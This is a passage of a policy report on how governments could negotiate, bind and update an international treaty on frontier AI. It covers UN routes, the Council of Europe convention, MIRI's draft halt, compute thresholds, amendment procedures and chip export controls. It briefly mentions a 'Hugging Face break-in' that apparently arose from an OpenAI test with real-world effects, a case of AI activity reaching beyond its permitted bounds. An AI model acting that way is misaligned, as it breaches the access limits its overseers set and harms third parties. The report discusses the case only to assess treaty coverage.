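| General Assembly vote | Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | Moderate; just over six years from first resolution to adoption | Broad, but each state decides whether to ratify | High |
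| Conference of willing states | Mine ban, 1997; nuclear ban, 2017 | Fast; often under two years | Only the willing | Very high |
| US-China agreement that others join | Partial nuclear test ban, 1963 (US, Soviet and British) | Fast once both want it, otherwise it never starts | Most frontier developers from the first day | Low at the start, though either could leave later |

The advantage of consensus is that the states with the weapons take part in the negotiations. Guterres and the ICRC's president had called the November conference "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. The Conference on Disarmament, which also works by consensus, produced the Chemical Weapons Convention because the major powers wanted it. For frontier AI, though, consensus among all states would give a veto to many governments that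 have no frontier developers. Russia, for example, could block rules on models that only American and Chinese companies can build.

The weapons convention may contain a way around its own veto. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), any party can propose a protocol in writing under Article 8, and if a majority of the parties agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. A majority is 65, and 70 parties had already said they were ready to negotiate. However, a state that supports negotiations in a joint statement may hesitate to force them on the United States. The conference would also need its own decision rule, and if it chose consensus, Russia could block the text there.

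Putting a treaty to a vote in the UN General Assembly removes the veto that consensus rules give each state over the text. Negotiators of the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, worked by consensus until Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final draft on 28 March 2013. The draft's supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The treaty entered into force in December 2014.

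The vote could not make any state ratify the treaty. Russia abstained and has never joined. The United States voted in favour and signed but never ratified, and in 2019 President Trump renounced the signature. China also abstained but joined in 2020, so a state that stays out at first may join later.

Votes on military AI suggest that an AI treaty would face similar gaps. In 2025 the General Assembly demanded human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Most nuclear-armed states did not vote for it, and the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it.

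A separate conference of willing states is the quickest multilateral route. Governments used it to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, both times after talks under the weapons convention had failed to produce a ban. Some observers and former military officers want states to prepare to do the same for autonomous weapons, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons shows the danger of negotiating without the powers that matter most. The General Assembly voted in December 2016 to hold a negotiating conference. After only about four weeks of talks, the participating states adopted the treaty in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, and it entered into force in 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part, and none has joined, so although the treaty is strict and binding, it has not obliged any government to give up a warhead. Its supporters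 may be right that it adds to the stigma against nuclear weapons and could influence governments later, but AI changes within months, so a stigma that took decades to have an effect would do little to control it.

If the current signatories of the September call banned dangerous training runs, the ban could end up the same way, since they govern few of the companies that could carry out such a run. The ban would have more effect if the signatories also controlled something the developers need, such as access to their markets.

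An agreement between the United States and China would solve the problem of coverage, and there is a precedent for negotiating such an agreement quickly. In July 1963 American, Soviet and British negotiators agreed on the partial nuclear test ban in ten days, though their governments had been discussing a test ban since 1958. They finished quickly only because they left out underground tests, for which they could not agree on inspections. The treaty was in force by October, and more than 100 other states eventually joined. France and China refused and went on testing in the atmosphere.

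Inspections are also the main obstacle now. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that the United States has no incentive to restrict its companies through a treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept inspectors who would see confidential model weights and training processes. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September fits this analysis, because using it does not require either side to show the other a model. The two sides could follow the 1963 example and start with duties that outsiders can check without entering a laboratory, leaving the rest for later. Other states would then have to accept a text they had no part in writing, and that text might protect the two powers' lead as well as everyone's safety.

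Governments can also combine routes. The United States and the Soviet Union largely wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty in a Geneva committee where other states could press for changes, and the General Assembly voted to endorse it in June 1968. That sequence is the most promising for limits on AI training because it starts with the states that would have to comply. For testing and incident reporting, a group of willing states could start sooner and let the two powers join later.

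### Where current initiatives fit

The UN has two new bodies for AI, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither they nor the risk framework that Guterres proposed in Bridgetown has a mandate to draft a treaty. Chatham House warns that UN consensus tends to produce whatever the least willing member will accept. It finds that the UN, the G20 and others have not made substantial progress on governing AI.

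UN members also disagree about what the problem is. Renata Dwan, who worked on the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology, told the podcast host Goldberg that some developing countries had been suspicious of the word "safety". They feared another arrangement like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the states that already had a technology kept it from everyone else. Dwan now sees more agreement that governments need to discuss safety. A mandate that covered only dangers would revive the suspicion, so drafters may need to cover access to AI as well from the start.

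The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, includes the United States but not China. In 2023 it produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. It could help allies prepare a common position, but China would probably see a treaty that began there as a Western project. The G20 includes both countries, along with India, Brazil and other large economies. It works by consensus and issues political declarations, so it is better suited to endorsing a mandate for treaty negotiations than to conducting them.

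In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. China has presented it mainly as a way to share AI's benefits with developing countries and coordinate their rules, which appeals to the governments Dwan described. On the map of routes, it is closest to a conference of willing states, but with one of the two leading AI powers at its centre. Without the United States, it would leave out American developers, while the September group has neither American nor Chinese developers. If each project wrote its own standards, companies could face two rival sets of rules, neither of which would bind the other side's most capable models.

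The group behind the September call is the most likely to organise a conference of willing states, but so far it has promised only expert talks without a timetable. Switzerland is due to host the next AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Earlier summits in the series, which began at Bletchley, ended in declarations. Another declaration could still be useful if it named a date and a forum for negotiations, as Canada's invitation did for landmines. The summit falls within the year that Guterres gave states for the risk framework, so they could discuss there whether any part of the framework should become binding.

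### Enforcing existing law in the meantime

Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch objected to the September call, arguing that a global agreement would take years while governments left existing laws unenforced. He welcomed the aim of averting danger, according to cash.ch, but his organisation warned against time-consuming sham solutions. The slow pace of the weapons talks supports his point about timing. Those talks also show how a negotiation can serve states that want no rules, since a government can point to the talks when asked what it is doing.

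His alternative is slower than it sounds, though. According to Chatham House, regulators mostly lack the computing power to evaluate frontier models themselves and rely on what companies choose to report or show them. It also reports that the EU's AI Act, finalised in 2024, allocated €1 billion for enforcement and implementation, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion for 2026. Prosecutors can act after a break-in without testing a model, but by then the damage has already happened.

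Enforcing domestic law can also make a treaty easier to accept. A government that already requires independent testing would give up little by promising the same in a treaty, and in return its companies' foreign competitors would have to follow the same rule.

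## Legal form, entry into force and amendment

Once governments have a mandate, they have to choose what kind of treaty to write. They can start with a framework convention and add protocols later, put the limits, the inspections and the organisation into one detailed treaty, or sign several agreements that each cover a single duty, such as reporting incidents.

| | Framework convention with protocols | One detailed treaty | Set of narrow agreements |
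|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier example | Vienna Convention on ozone (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | US-Soviet agreements on nuclear accidents (1971) and incidents at sea (1972) |
| What states accept first | Goals, meetings and reports | Limits, inspections and an organisation, all at once | One duty at a time |
| Main advantage | Reluctant states can join early | Negotiators can trade one clause for another | Quick, and one failure does not sink the rest |
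| Main danger | The protocols may never follow | Talks can take a decade | Gaps, with nobody responsible for the whole |

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that states should explore a framework convention on AI safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. He thought it was too late to call for a halt. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* reports that Türkiye wanted a UN convention, Britain wanted global principles, and Germany wanted mandatory testing and incident reporting.

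Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, complained that very few proposals for governing AI had discussed treaty design. They examined a framework convention as an alternative to separate treaties on separate problems. Such conventions have a mixed record. The ozone protocol followed its convention quickly, but governments signed the climate convention in 1992 and the first binding emissions targets took effect only in 2005.

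### The Council of Europe's convention

Governments have already written one AI treaty meant to be legally binding, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, whose full title also mentions human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU.

Parties to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess the risks of AI systems, give people whose rights a system has violated a way to seek a remedy, and set up independent oversight. They must also consider whether to ban uses that they judge incompatible with human rights. Each party reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining. The convention has no compute threshold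 and no inspectors, and most duties require only "appropriate" measures, a qualifier that also weakened the Bletchley Declaration.

The scope is narrower than the title suggests:

- **National security.** A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although these must still comply with international law.
- **Defence.** National defence is outside the convention altogether.
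- **Research.** Systems that are not yet available for use are exempt, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- **Private companies.** The full obligations apply to public authorities and to companies working for them. For all other companies, each party chooses between applying the same obligations and taking "other appropriate measures".

Parties have already made different choices about private companies, according to Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway will apply the convention's obligations to them in full. The EU will do so through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures.

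*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) traces these gaps to the two parties that dominated the talks, the European Commission and the United States. The United States had no comprehensive AI law, and its officials wanted to regulate only the public sector. Many European governments cared more about attracting members than about an ambitious text. They could accept a weaker treaty because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU anyway. Civil-society groups, including AlgorithmWatch, warned that the treaty could become little more than a declaration of principles.

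The Hugging Face break-in shows how little the convention would add on frontier safety. The research exemption might not have covered OpenAI's test, since the test had effects in the real world. But because OpenAI is a private company, the United States could have decided for itself which measures were appropriate, even if it had been a party.

The convention is not in force. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. According to the Council of Europe, five signatories must ratify, including at least three of its member states, and the convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so the three will probably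 have to come from the 15 non-EU members that have signed, such as Norway and Switzerland. If the fifth ratification came in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

China did not help draft the convention and cannot sign it now, as the South Korean news site OhmyNews points out. The parties could invite China to join once the treaty is in force.

### Drafts that would limit frontier models

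Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett among them, published a far stricter text in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop work towards AI that far exceeds humans at every intellectual task. The halt would last until developers could proceed safely, which might take decades. Its main provisions are these:

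1. States prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither.
2. Nobody may keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
3. States locate existing AI chips, track new ones and check what their owners use them for.
4. States restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement impossible to verify.
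5. An Executive Council governs the agreement. It begins with the United States and China and can admit others.

The upper threshold is less than a hundredth of the compute that the largest training runs of 2025 probably used. It would have prohibited the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The limit on chips follows from the thresholds, because 16 chips would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one if each performed 10^15 operations per second.

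This is one detailed treaty, but MIRI does not want its numbers to be permanent. The parties could change them at any time, and Scher and colleagues keep the council small partly so that it can act fast. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that the numbers might not belong in the treaty at all. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, left the details of inspection to agreements between each country and the IAEA.

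Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they list its drawbacks, including the loss of the American lead. They also describe a staged version that starts with weaker measures. Their draft is most useful as a worked example of what a strict treaty would need to contain.

Others have also drafted treaties based on compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the nuclear and chemical treaties to design a global moratorium. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposed a milder treaty that would require audits of models above a compute threshold.

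In November 2026, the legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) made a case for an agreement between the United States and China in the online journal Just Security. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each state. That can hold only if each state can tell whether the other is holding back, so the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, matters more. There they argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. MIRI also thinks verification is feasible, but wants to use it to enforce a halt.

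### Narrow agreements

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September is very narrow. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other without limiting either. Governments can make such measures binding, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972 with an agreement on how their warships should behave near each other. It took effect the day it was signed.

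Some writers would combine narrow rules instead of negotiating a comprehensive treaty. An opinion article in the Indian Express, *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, favours binding national laws, agreed thresholds for testing and mandatory incident reports, with inspections only for the most capable systems. Robert Trager of Oxford University wants a summit declaration to create a standards body, according to Actualno's *Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари* (2026). His model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. About 200 jurisdictions now apply its standards. Trager thinks governments could set up the AI body in months.

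Incident reporting and testing suit this approach because each is useful by itself. A cap on training is harder to separate from the rest, since neither the United States nor China would accept a cap without knowing how inspectors would check the other country's compliance. States would have to adopt the limits and the inspections together, as they did in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### When a treaty begins to bind

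The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, opened for signature on 24 September 1996 and is still not in force. An annex lists 44 states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors, and all of them must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force. Nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but never ratified; India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

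Nearly 180 states have ratified the test ban. It would have been in force for about 25 years if it had required only a set number of ratifications, like the 65 for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The negotiators instead required ratification by 44 named states, because a test ban without the nuclear powers would achieve little. This gave each of the 44, including North Korea, a veto, and each holdout can point to another as its reason for waiting.

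Requiring only a set number of ratifications has the opposite problem, because a treaty can then enter into force without the states that hold the technology it restricts. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons needed only 50 ratifications and entered into force without any nuclear-armed state.

Some treaties have used intermediate rules for entry into force. The Montreal Protocol required at least 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986. The Kyoto Protocol required 55 ratifications, including from industrialised countries that had produced 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify, Kyoto could not take effect without Russia, which used its position to win European support for joining the World Trade Organization.

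An AI treaty could weight ratifications by computing power in the same way. However, the United States hosts most of the world's AI computing power, so any threshold above half would in effect require US ratification. It might be simpler to name the required states in the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states. A similar clause in an AI treaty might read: "This treaty enters into force 90 days after the United States, China and 20 other states have ratified it." Two governments would then have a veto, rather than 44.

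The entry-into-force clause should also cover the possibility that its conditions are not met. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, set demanding conditions but let each state waive them for itself. By 1969 it was in force for eleven states, long before the whole region had joined. States can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally, as they did with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade for 47 years.

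### Changing a limit without a new treaty

A compute threshold will need regular revision because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computation. Ordinary treaty amendment is badly suited to such revision. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, so a lower threshold might apply in China but not in the United States. The Council of Europe's AI convention avoids this split by requiring every party to accept an amendment, but this lets any one party block it.

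Drafters of earlier treaties got around the problem by putting technical limits in annexes with their own, faster rules.

Parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances can "adjust" the limits on chemicals it already covers. They circulate a proposal six months before a meeting and try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the industrialised countries that vote. The new limit binds every party six months after official notice, without ratification, and a party that objects can avoid it only by leaving the Protocol. Adding a new chemical still requires a formal amendment. The parties used both procedures in London in June 1990. The adjustments, which replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out, took effect in just over eight months, while the amendment adding other chemicals took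 more than two years.

The main treaty on safety at sea uses tacit acceptance for amendments, which treats silence as consent. An amendment adopted by a two-thirds majority counts as accepted unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object within a set period of at least a year. It takes effect six months later, except for parties that objected. Governments introduced this rule in 1974 because amendments to the previous treaty had never collected enough acceptances. In December 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, they used it to impose security rules on ships and ports, which took effect in July 2004.

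An amendment can take effect by tacit acceptance only after governments have voted to adopt it. In October 2025 the United States threatened tariffs and visa restrictions against supporters of a carbon charge on shipping, and governments voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the most dangerous substances in schedules. When a party proposes a change to them, the Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the council favours the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change takes effect 180 days after notice of approval. If any party objects, the proposal goes to the conference of all parties, which can decide by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus.

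The United States, Canada and the Netherlands used this procedure in October 2018, seven months after attackers poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok nerve agent. Russia submitted a rival proposal, and the question went to the full conference. In November 2019 the parties agreed by consensus to add Novichok agents and another group of nerve agents, the first additions to the schedules. The change took effect on 7 June 2020, 20 months after the first proposal. Novichok attacks were already illegal during that time because the convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon. Listing the agents added duties to declare them and admit inspectors.

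The table applies these procedures to an AI threshold. The last column starts with a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP when a government proposes a lower limit, and shows how much compute the same capability would require when the new limit took effect. It assumes that the requirement halves every 8.4 months, which is the central estimate by Ho and colleagues.

| Procedure | Can one party refuse the new limit? | Time from proposal | Compute needed by then |
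|---|---|---|---|
| Formal amendment, as for ozone in 1990 | Yes | About 31 months | 8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Tacit acceptance, as in shipping | Yes | At least 24 months | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chemical schedules with an objection, as in 2018–2020 | No | 20 months | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Adjustment, as for ozone in 1990 | Only by leaving | About 14 months | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chemical schedules without an objection | Yes, but only until the conference overrules it | About 12 months | 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP |

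Even under the fastest procedure, the requirement falls by almost two-thirds before a change takes effect. Governments could allow for this delay by proposing the threshold they expect to need by then. They could also write a schedule into the treaty that lowers the threshold by a fixed proportion each year unless the parties vote to stop it. The Montreal Protocol had a schedule of cuts from the start. A schedule would remove the delay, but estimates of how fast the requirement falls vary so much that the threshold could soon be far too strict or too loose.

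An adjustment procedure seems best suited to a cap on training because no developer's home government could exempt itself. The voting rule would need to reflect who bears the burden. For example, the required two-thirds majority might have to include both the United States and China.

Testing standards could tolerate more variation, as aviation rules do. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization adopts standards by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of member countries disapprove. A country that cannot comply files a notice of how its own rules differ. Regroup Playbook credits this rulebook with carrying the industry from propeller planes to jets that can land themselves. The same procedure would not work for a cap on training, because any country could exempt itself by filing a difference.

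### Consent in Washington and Beijing

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty before the president can ratify it, so 34 senators can block one. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26 and attached 28 conditions. Two years later it rejected the nuclear test ban treaty, which got 48 votes when it needed 67. In July 1997, five months before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, senators had voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that bound only industrialised countries. The protocol bound only those countries, and no president sent it to the Senate.

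Most American international agreements do not go through the Senate's two-thirds vote. Congress can approve an agreement by simple majorities in both houses, as it did in 1972 with a five-year freeze on Soviet and American missile launchers. A president can also conclude some agreements alone, under existing powers. The agreement on incidents at sea was made this way, and a binding version of the US-China incident channel could be too.

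Executive agreements have two weaknesses for anything more ambitious. First, a president can easily abandon an agreement that a predecessor signed. Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement on climate without a Senate vote, Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined it and Trump left it again. Second, a 1961 law prevents the president from limiting American armaments "in a militarily significant manner" without a treaty or an act of Congress. A limit on purely commercial models might fall outside that law, but one that covered the Pentagon's models probably would not.

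Congress would have to pass a law if a treaty required companies to admit inspectors. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, and inspections of commercial plants in the country began only in 2000. At the present pace of AI development, a three-year delay would undo much of a treaty's value, so Congress would need to pass the domestic law before ratification or at the same time.

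But the treaty would first need a US president's support. According to the Indian Express, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September that the United States rejects centralised international control of AI.

China's cabinet, the State Council, negotiates treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, decides whether to ratify the important ones. The committee needs only a simple majority and usually meets every two months, so it can act quickly once the Communist Party's leaders have decided. China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on the same day as the United States. It signed the nuclear test ban treaty the day it opened for signature but has not ratified it in 30 years. The easier procedure evidently does not make China's leaders more willing to ratify, and they have little reason to ratify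 first when the US Senate might refuse.

### Whether fast updating weakens democratic consent

If a legislature approved a treaty with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a conference of diplomats lowered the threshold to 10^25 two years later, companies that no legislator had in mind would have new duties. Voters would not have elected most of the people who made the rule and could not remove them.

In 2006 a US federal appeals court rejected an environmental group's request to enforce a decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties about methyl bromide, a pesticide. The court reasoned that treating such decisions as American law would raise serious constitutional problems, because an international body would be making law for the United States.

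Congress had found a partial solution for the protocol's main limits in 1990, when it instructed the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up the American phase-out whenever the parties tightened their schedule. Elected legislators thus agreed in advance to a method for changing the numbers. They could do the same for AI, and keep more control, by setting a range within which the parties could move the threshold, for instance between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. The parties would need a new ratification to go outside that range or to regulate something other than training.

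Leaving the threshold alone also changes what the legislature approved. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold exempts models it was written to cover, without a vote on that change.

The objection is stronger against MIRI's Executive Council, where two governments could change limits that applied in every member country. One of the two does not hold competitive national elections. The Council of Europe's process was more open, but Hoxtell concludes that restricted participation weakened its democratic legitimacy. The EU's consent did involve elected representatives, since the European Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

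An AI treaty could give legislatures time to object before a new threshold took effect. A 90-day period, like the one for chemical schedules, would be too short for most parliaments, but each extra month would leave the new threshold more out of date. Letting states refuse a change, as in shipping, would give legislatures more control. But if the United States or China refused a lower threshold, it would not apply to most of the companies it was meant for.

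## Controls on chips, training, models and uses

A cap on training compute is only one limit that states could accept. Governments could also step in earlier, when factories make and sell the chips, or later, when a company releases a model, someone uses it, or something goes wrong.

| Point of control | Duty | Who bears it | Trigger | What it would prevent | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
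| Chip manufacture and sale | Record sales and supply only approved buyers | Chip makers and exporters | Chip performance | A secret build-up of computing power | Smuggling, chips already sold, chip makers outside the treaty |
| Data centres | Register, report computing power, identify large customers | Owners and cloud companies | Size of the site or of a customer's share | Anonymous rental of enough chips for a large training run | Customers who split work among sites or shell companies |
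| Training runs | Report, seek approval or stay below a cap | Developers | Expected compute | The creation of a dangerous model | More efficient training, improvements after training |
| Testing and release | Admit outside evaluators before deployment | Developers | Compute, test results or developer size | Release of a model with dangerous abilities | Abilities that tests miss, accidents during tests |
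| Model weights | Guard them against theft | Developers and data centres | Compute or test results | Theft by criminals or rival states | Insiders, deliberate publication |
| Use: DNA synthesis | Screen orders and customers | DNA suppliers and makers of synthesis machines | Every order | Turning a design into a pathogen | A single supplier that does not screen |
| Use: hacking | Restrict the strongest abilities to vetted users | Developers | Test results and the user's identity | Serious attacks by unskilled people | Defenders need the same abilities |
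| Use: nuclear command | Leave the launch decision to humans | Nuclear-armed states | Always applies | A launch caused by a machine's error | Outsiders cannot see inside command systems |
| Incident reporting | Report serious failures and near misses | Developers and large users | The event itself | The same failure happening elsewhere | Incidents nobody notices, fear of lawsuits |

Controls on chips and training affect every later use of a model, including the harmless ones. Controls on particular uses burden fewer people but apply only after the model exists.

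### Compute, capability or size

Most of these duties need a threshold, so that a student training a small model does not have to file reports. Governments can base it on the compute used to train a model, what the model can do in tests, or the size of the company that builds it.

A developer can estimate compute in advance, but compute is hard to define in law. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists questions that drafters would have to settle: whether to count the computation used to generate artificial training data, whether to count repeated work twice when a run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, and how to treat a model that goes on learning after release. Companies would have an incentive to choose whichever answers kept them just under the limit.

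Training compute has also become a poorer guide to what a model can do. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the governor vetoed it that September. The same month, OpenAI released an early version of o1, which improves its answers by computing for longer on each question. It also released o1-mini, a much smaller model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

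A capability threshold measures the danger more directly, but it can be applied only once there is a model to test. It can also discourage testing if developers come under the rules only when they find a dangerous ability. Mandatory outside tests would remove much of the incentive to avoid looking, but governments would then need another way to decide which models to test.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers instead of particular models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Start-ups would be exempt. The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, and rules for companies can also cover risks that have little to do with any one model, such as a laboratory failing to vet its staff or protect its research secrets.

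The spending threshold was proposed with American law in mind, and it would work less well in a treaty. A billion dollars pays for more engineers in China than in California, state laboratories may not publish accounts, and companies can split into affiliates. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, so an important Chinese developer might fall below the threshold, and a small group that had learned to build a dangerous model cheaply certainly would.

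A treaty could combine compute, spending and test results. Compute and spending are both known in advance, so the treaty could use either to determine which developers must give notice and admit evaluators. It could then use test results to determine what a developer has to do about a particular model.

### Recent rules in the EU and the United States

| Rule | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 |
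|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP, which the law presumes pose "systemic risk", must test them, reduce risks, secure them and report serious incidents | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP must report critical incidents; those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
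| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US executive order | The government may review certain frontier systems for 30 days before deployment, if the developer agrees | Signed on 2 June 2026 |
| US directive on two Anthropic models | The company had to cut off all foreign nationals | Imposed on 12 June 2026, lifted on 30 June |
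| US rule on remote access to chips | Exporters need a licence to supply data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November 2026; comments open until 19 January 2027 |
| US control on model weights | Exporters needed a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad | Published in January 2025, never enforced, rescinded in November 2026 |

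The European and state laws would be the easiest to copy into a treaty, because the leading American developers already have to follow the EU's and California's, and New York's takes effect in January. All three laws require incident reporting and use compute as a trigger, although the EU's threshold is a tenth of California's. But none of them requires an outside evaluator to approve a model before release. The state laws also may not last, because of a proposed three-year ban on state AI laws. More than 200 state legislators urged Congress in June to drop the ban, according to the Future of Life Institute's *What does global governance of AI look like?*.

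### Chips, data centres and training runs

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs US export controls, announced the November rule as a way to stop this workaround.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. The rule covers data centres anywhere in the world. Total processing performance multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) estimates that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or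 H200 chips. If each performed 10^15 operations per second, 750 chips would take more than four years to reach 10^26 FLOP and about 15 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the cap in MIRI's draft treaty.

Treaty drafters could borrow several details of the rule. It counts sites that pool their computing power as one, which makes it harder to avoid the limit by spreading a run across several buildings. It also covers chips already abroad, so a data centre needs authorisation to start renting them to a restricted customer, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data centre will not explain how it checks its customers, the government presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

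The rule exempts computing power that serves only "commercial recommender systems", such as those that suggest products to shoppers, as long as an online report is filed. That looks like a weak point, since the same chips can later be used to train language models.

It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. Data centres that already serve restricted customers on this scale have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Malaysia plans its own control and will make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

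The American rule may not survive a court challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was outside its rules, and it had supported a bill to extend them. The rule could also matter less over time. The Straits Times reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC China was ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chip it can get a licence to buy, because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind.

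China would never join a treaty that sorted customers by nationality, as the American rule does, but a treaty could instead sort them by whether they accept oversight. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, sketches such a system in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). Holders of large amounts of computing power would report its use to a national agency and an international one. Member states would agree on limits with the international agency and make them legally binding at home, and the agency could lower the limits as training became more efficient. Members would get technical help, and countries that stayed out would face export restrictions on advanced chips.

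Controls on new sales do not affect chips already in use. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft, argue that these older chips will still matter even if new ones soon outnumber them, because a fixed number of unmonitored chips is enough to train a dangerous model, whatever share of the world's total they represent.

Their draft also limits how developers may train models. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only approved methods, such as those on a published list. Otherwise a developer could stay under the cap and still make a much more capable model with a new technique. They cite an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. The reason for restricting research is coherent, but few governments would want to tell scientists which methods they may try.

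### The order to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

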